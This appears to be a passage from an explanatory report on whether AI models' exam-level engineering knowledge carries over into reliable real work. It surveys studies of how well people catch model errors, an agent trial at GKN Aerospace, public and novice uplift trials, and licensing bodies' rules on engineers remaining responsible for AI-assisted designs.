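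A model can meet the standard. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores, but none of the six models tested produced work that Epoch AI would accept from its own staff. The tasks were in research and design, so the result doesn't show how the two models would do at engineering.

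## What happens when people use models that pass exams

An engineer normally describes the job to the model, reads the output, and decides whether to use it before anything goes to a client. The result depends on the engineer as well as the model, and an exam that the model takes alone doesn't measure how well the two work together.

### Catching a wrong answer

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested whether engineering students can tell when a model is wrong. They showed 38 students at one university four multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from GPT-5.1 and a short explanation. Two of the answers were wrong. The students were told not to use AI, and they said whether each answer was correct and how confident they were.

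| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they were more suspicious than gullible. But 12 of the 16 mistaken rejections came from a single question. The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgement was correct, because most were highly confident either way.

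These were fairly easy conditions for finding errors, because the questions were short and the survey asked directly whether each answer was right. Deutsch and Oca cite an earlier study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, in which participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. An engineer reading a long report has even less help, because nothing prompts them to check whether each page is correct.

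Half of the answers in the survey were wrong, far more than a leading model gets wrong on standard problems. On the truss test, GPT-6 Astra made six mistakes in 200 problems. A checker with the students' error rates would catch five or six of the mistakes but also reject about 41 of the 194 correct solutions. Rejecting a correct solution only wastes time, but a person who keeps finding that the model was right may start to check less carefully.

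Asking the model again would not have helped much, because Deutsch and Oca chose wrong answers that GPT-5.1 gave in most of its 100 attempts at the question. On two of the 20 mechanics questions they tried, the model picked the same wrong option every time.

Students who used AI more often tended to be worse at judging the answers, with a rank correlation of −0.36. With 38 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to −0.05, so the relationship could be strong or almost nonexistent. Students who find mechanics hard may also use AI more, so the correlation doesn't show that using AI made anyone worse at judging answers.

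A Boston University survey, reported in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that second explanation. Of the 196 students in a spring 2026 statics course, 105 agreed to take part and gave valid responses, and 99 of those answered the survey at the end. At the start of the course, 10 of 24 students in the top quarter by midterm marks had never used AI for mechanics, compared with 3 of 22 in the bottom quarter. Geng and colleagues caution that their data can't distinguish between weaker students turning to AI for help and heavy use replacing the practice students need.

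Apostolakis and colleagues report that by the end of the course, 84.2% of the students who gave an opinion agreed that they could evaluate whether an AI solution to a mechanics problem was correct. The survey didn't test whether they could, so the figure is evidence only of their confidence. In Deutsch and Oca's study, the totals imply that between 12 and 22 of the 38 students misjudged at least one of four answers. The comparison is limited because the two groups attended different universities, and students who can judge solutions may still make mistakes.

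What the Boston students said about checking is more informative. About 30 of the 99 said they solved the problem again themselves, up from 25 of 100 at the start. Another 26 read through the AI's steps, down from 34. The number who described little or no checking, or checking only in some circumstances, rose from 5 to 12, while the share using AI for mechanics at least weekly rose from 37% to 51%. (Language models sorted these written answers into categories, and nobody compared a sample with human coding, so small changes may not mean much.)

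Solving the problem again is the best of these checks because a wrong step in the AI's solution can't mislead someone who hasn't followed it. It also takes the most time, since the student does all the work the AI was meant to save. This may take twenty minutes for a homework problem, but it could take several days for a design with 30 constraints.

### Two engineers and a jet engine part

There is much less evidence about practising engineers. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a trial at GKN Aerospace, a manufacturer of jet engine components. Two engineers used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 for a real type of engineering task. The agent had to follow the company's written procedure and use the company's software to process the loads on an engine part into files for a structural analysis and compare them with the previous analysis.

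The researchers changed four things from the previous analysis. The loads came in a different file format and in imperial units, the attachment points had new names, and one force needed a correction factor of 1.04. A conventional script would have crashed on changes like these or, worse, run and given wrong results. For example, reading pounds of force as newtons understates a load by a factor of about 4.4.

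One engineer, who was used to working with agents, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps, let the agent do the whole job, and then inspected the script and the output. The other, who had never worked with one, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both got the same correct files. The researchers also ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and it handled all four changes every time.

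This is a good result on work that engineers are paid to do, and both engineers said the agent's actions were easy to follow. But Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call the test illustrative, and two engineers are too few to show how others would fare. Nobody measured how long the engineers would have taken without the agent. Ten successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. GKN employs the first author and paid their salary.

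The people who prepared the documents deserve some of the credit. While developing the test, the researchers found that the company's written procedure left out things that experienced engineers did from habit, and these had to be added before the agent could follow it. Other firms that give an agent their written procedures may find similar gaps.

The other recent evidence on engineering firms is mostly opinion. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association for American engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They consistently rejected the idea that AI would replace engineers' judgement. The institute says many firms are already adopting AI through individual experiments and new software, often without thorough rules for its use. It didn't set out to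 measure how common any of this is, and the interviewees' agreement about judgement doesn't show how good the models' work was.

Documented cases of a model's mistake getting into a finished engineering project are hard to find. Such mistakes may be rare, or firms may catch them first. Firms may also not report them, since they have little reason to publish that they had to redo a drawing.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues want a controlled study that measures the accuracy, time and confidence of the same engineers on similar tasks with and without an agent. Planting a few errors in the agent's work, without telling the engineers how many, would also help. Deutsch and Oca did something like this with students in their survey, but nobody appears to have done it with practising engineers and a full-length assignment.

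Such a study would still not measure how using models affects people who are learning the job. Engineers can check a model's work partly because they have done the same work themselves, and the ACEC Research Institute lists the development of judgement among the risks firms need to manage. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice results but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version designed for tutoring largely removed this harm. Junior engineers differ from high school students, but they also learn by practice, so a firm's rules for how they use a model may matter as much as its decision to allow one.

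### When the model knows and the user doesn't

Medical research has tested more directly whether a model's knowledge reaches the person using it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say what condition the person might have and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source they liked.

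| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could identify the conditions on their own, but accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points when members of the public had to describe the problem and interpret the reply. People often left out important details, and sometimes the model named the right condition but the person didn't use it.

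The first column most resembles an exam score. A model given the whole scenario could nearly always name a relevant condition, much as a model given a complete beam question can find the stress. The second column shows that even the models alone had more trouble deciding what to do.

Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures that occurred with real people. A model playing the client in an engineering test may therefore be a poor substitute for a real client, who may not know that a dimension is missing.

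The second trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory and randomly divided 153 novices into a group with access to AI models and a group with only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. The models' knowledge of biology wasn't enough to make novices clearly better at laboratory work, though a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit.

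The problem of incomplete descriptions carries over best to engineering. The maintenance manager who wants to hang a hoist over the pump room could ask a model whether a steel beam of a certain size will hold two tonnes. The model could calculate the bending stress correctly and answer yes. If the manager didn't mention that the bolts at one end had rusted, the answer would be wrong for that beam, and a better score in mechanics wouldn't fix it. A better model might ask about the bolts, but a mechanics exam doesn't test whether it would.

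The gap is probably not the same size for engineers. Bean and colleagues tested lay people and the biology trial tested novices, whereas a structural engineer knows to mention the bolts and would notice if the model ignored them. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the biology trial used models from mid-2025, well before the agents that can now open a project folder and look for the missing information themselves. Laboratory work also depends on handling materials, while much of an engineer's work is calculation and writing.

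An engineer working outside their own field is more like the people in these trials. The engineer may not know which details to give the model or which replies to distrust, and a model that does well in every subject makes it tempting to take on the work anyway.

### Who answers for the design

US licensing rules deal with that temptation through responsible charge. *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, explains that NCEES's model law defines this as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, and adds that the engineer must take part "from conception to completion". The engineer or people under the engineer's direction make the engineering decisions.

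Under that definition, checking a finished drawing isn't enough. If an agent designs a bridge on its own and an engineer finds no fault in the result, the engineer still hasn't been in responsible charge, however careful the check. Of the two GKN engineers, the one who went step by step was closer to what NSPE describes. The one who delegated at least approved the plan first. (GKN's engine business is Swedish, so the American rule is only a comparison.)

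NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* presents an ethics case, not a documented accident, in which an engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and checked it thoroughly. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure, but gave them only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had dimensions that didn't line up and lacked safety features that local rules required.

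NSPE's ethics board did not object to using AI for either task. It faulted Engineer A for sealing the plans without having maintained responsible charge. Engineer A had checked the report well, but the board still found the work on it partly unethical, because Engineer A had put the client's confidential information into the software without permission and left out technical citations. The board found that engineers have no general duty to tell a client about AI use unless the contract requires it, but advised them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

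NCEES adopted its own position on AI in 2025. Under it, licensed engineers remain responsible for decisions, must check AI results independently, and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces the position for the state's licensees, with a covering letter explaining that it isn't Idaho law.

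Relying on a model for unfamiliar subjects can raise an engineer's exam score. A model's breadth is less useful in licensed practice, because NCEES says engineers should not take on work unless they are competent to judge it. A vibration specialist can still use the model to learn that a noisy pump may have a fluids problem, and then call someone who knows about fluids.

State boards can set their own rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI software as a tool and says neither the state's practice laws nor the board's rules directly ban it. The National Society of Professional Engineers says anyone who designs or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer.

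Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies. Many European countries let engineers certify or sign off work in their field, and they say that this responsibility is personal and that an engineer can't delegate it to a tool. They add that the amount of checking should depend on the risk. Tidying the wording of a document needs only a basic review, while anything that influences a design decision or a safety-critical part needs formal verification and an independent review.

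Cortis and colleagues also distinguish checking that a result is correct from checking that it suits its purpose. For the hoist, the first check would confirm that the stress is 50 MPa. The second would determine whether the crew should be using that beam at all.

Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers offers a simpler rule, which is to check a model's work as though a graduate had produced it. This is a good guide to how much to check, but less reliable for where to look. Senior engineers know graduates' usual mistakes from having seen many of them and made most of them themselves. Models do badly on different exam questions than graduates do, so an engineer who checks only where graduates usually go wrong may miss the model's errors.

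### A signature and a sound design

These bodies agree that a person must be legally responsible for the design. That requirement is not evidence of whether the model's work is good or bad, because a model could produce flawless designs for years and still be unable to hold a licence, and a licensed engineer can sign a bad drawing.

In a policy adopted in July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers says that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer (ASCE, 2024). This is clear enough as a rule about who must take responsibility, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about what AI can do. That claim needs evidence, and would need new evidence with each generation of models. A firm can't reject that evidence just because the model has no licence, or use a high test score as a reason to do without the engineer.

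The time a model saves depends on how long its work takes to check and how often that work is usable. Suppose a design takes an engineer 10 hours without a model. With one, the engineer spends an hour explaining the job and three hours checking the result, and starts again by hand if the design is unusable. If 41% of designs are usable, roughly the share of Claude Opus 5.5's designs that met every hard constraint on PLE, the average is 1 + 3 + 0.59 × 10, or 9.9 hours, so the firm saves almost no time. If 90% are usable, the average falls to 5 hours.

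These times are invented, and most engineers would repair a faulty design rather than discard it. If repairs took four hours instead of ten, even the 41% model would bring the average down to about 6.4 hours. The calculation also assumes that the engineer catches every unusable design. A firm can measure all of these quantities on its own work, and can test how often its engineers catch faults by adding a few known errors to the designs it sends for checking.
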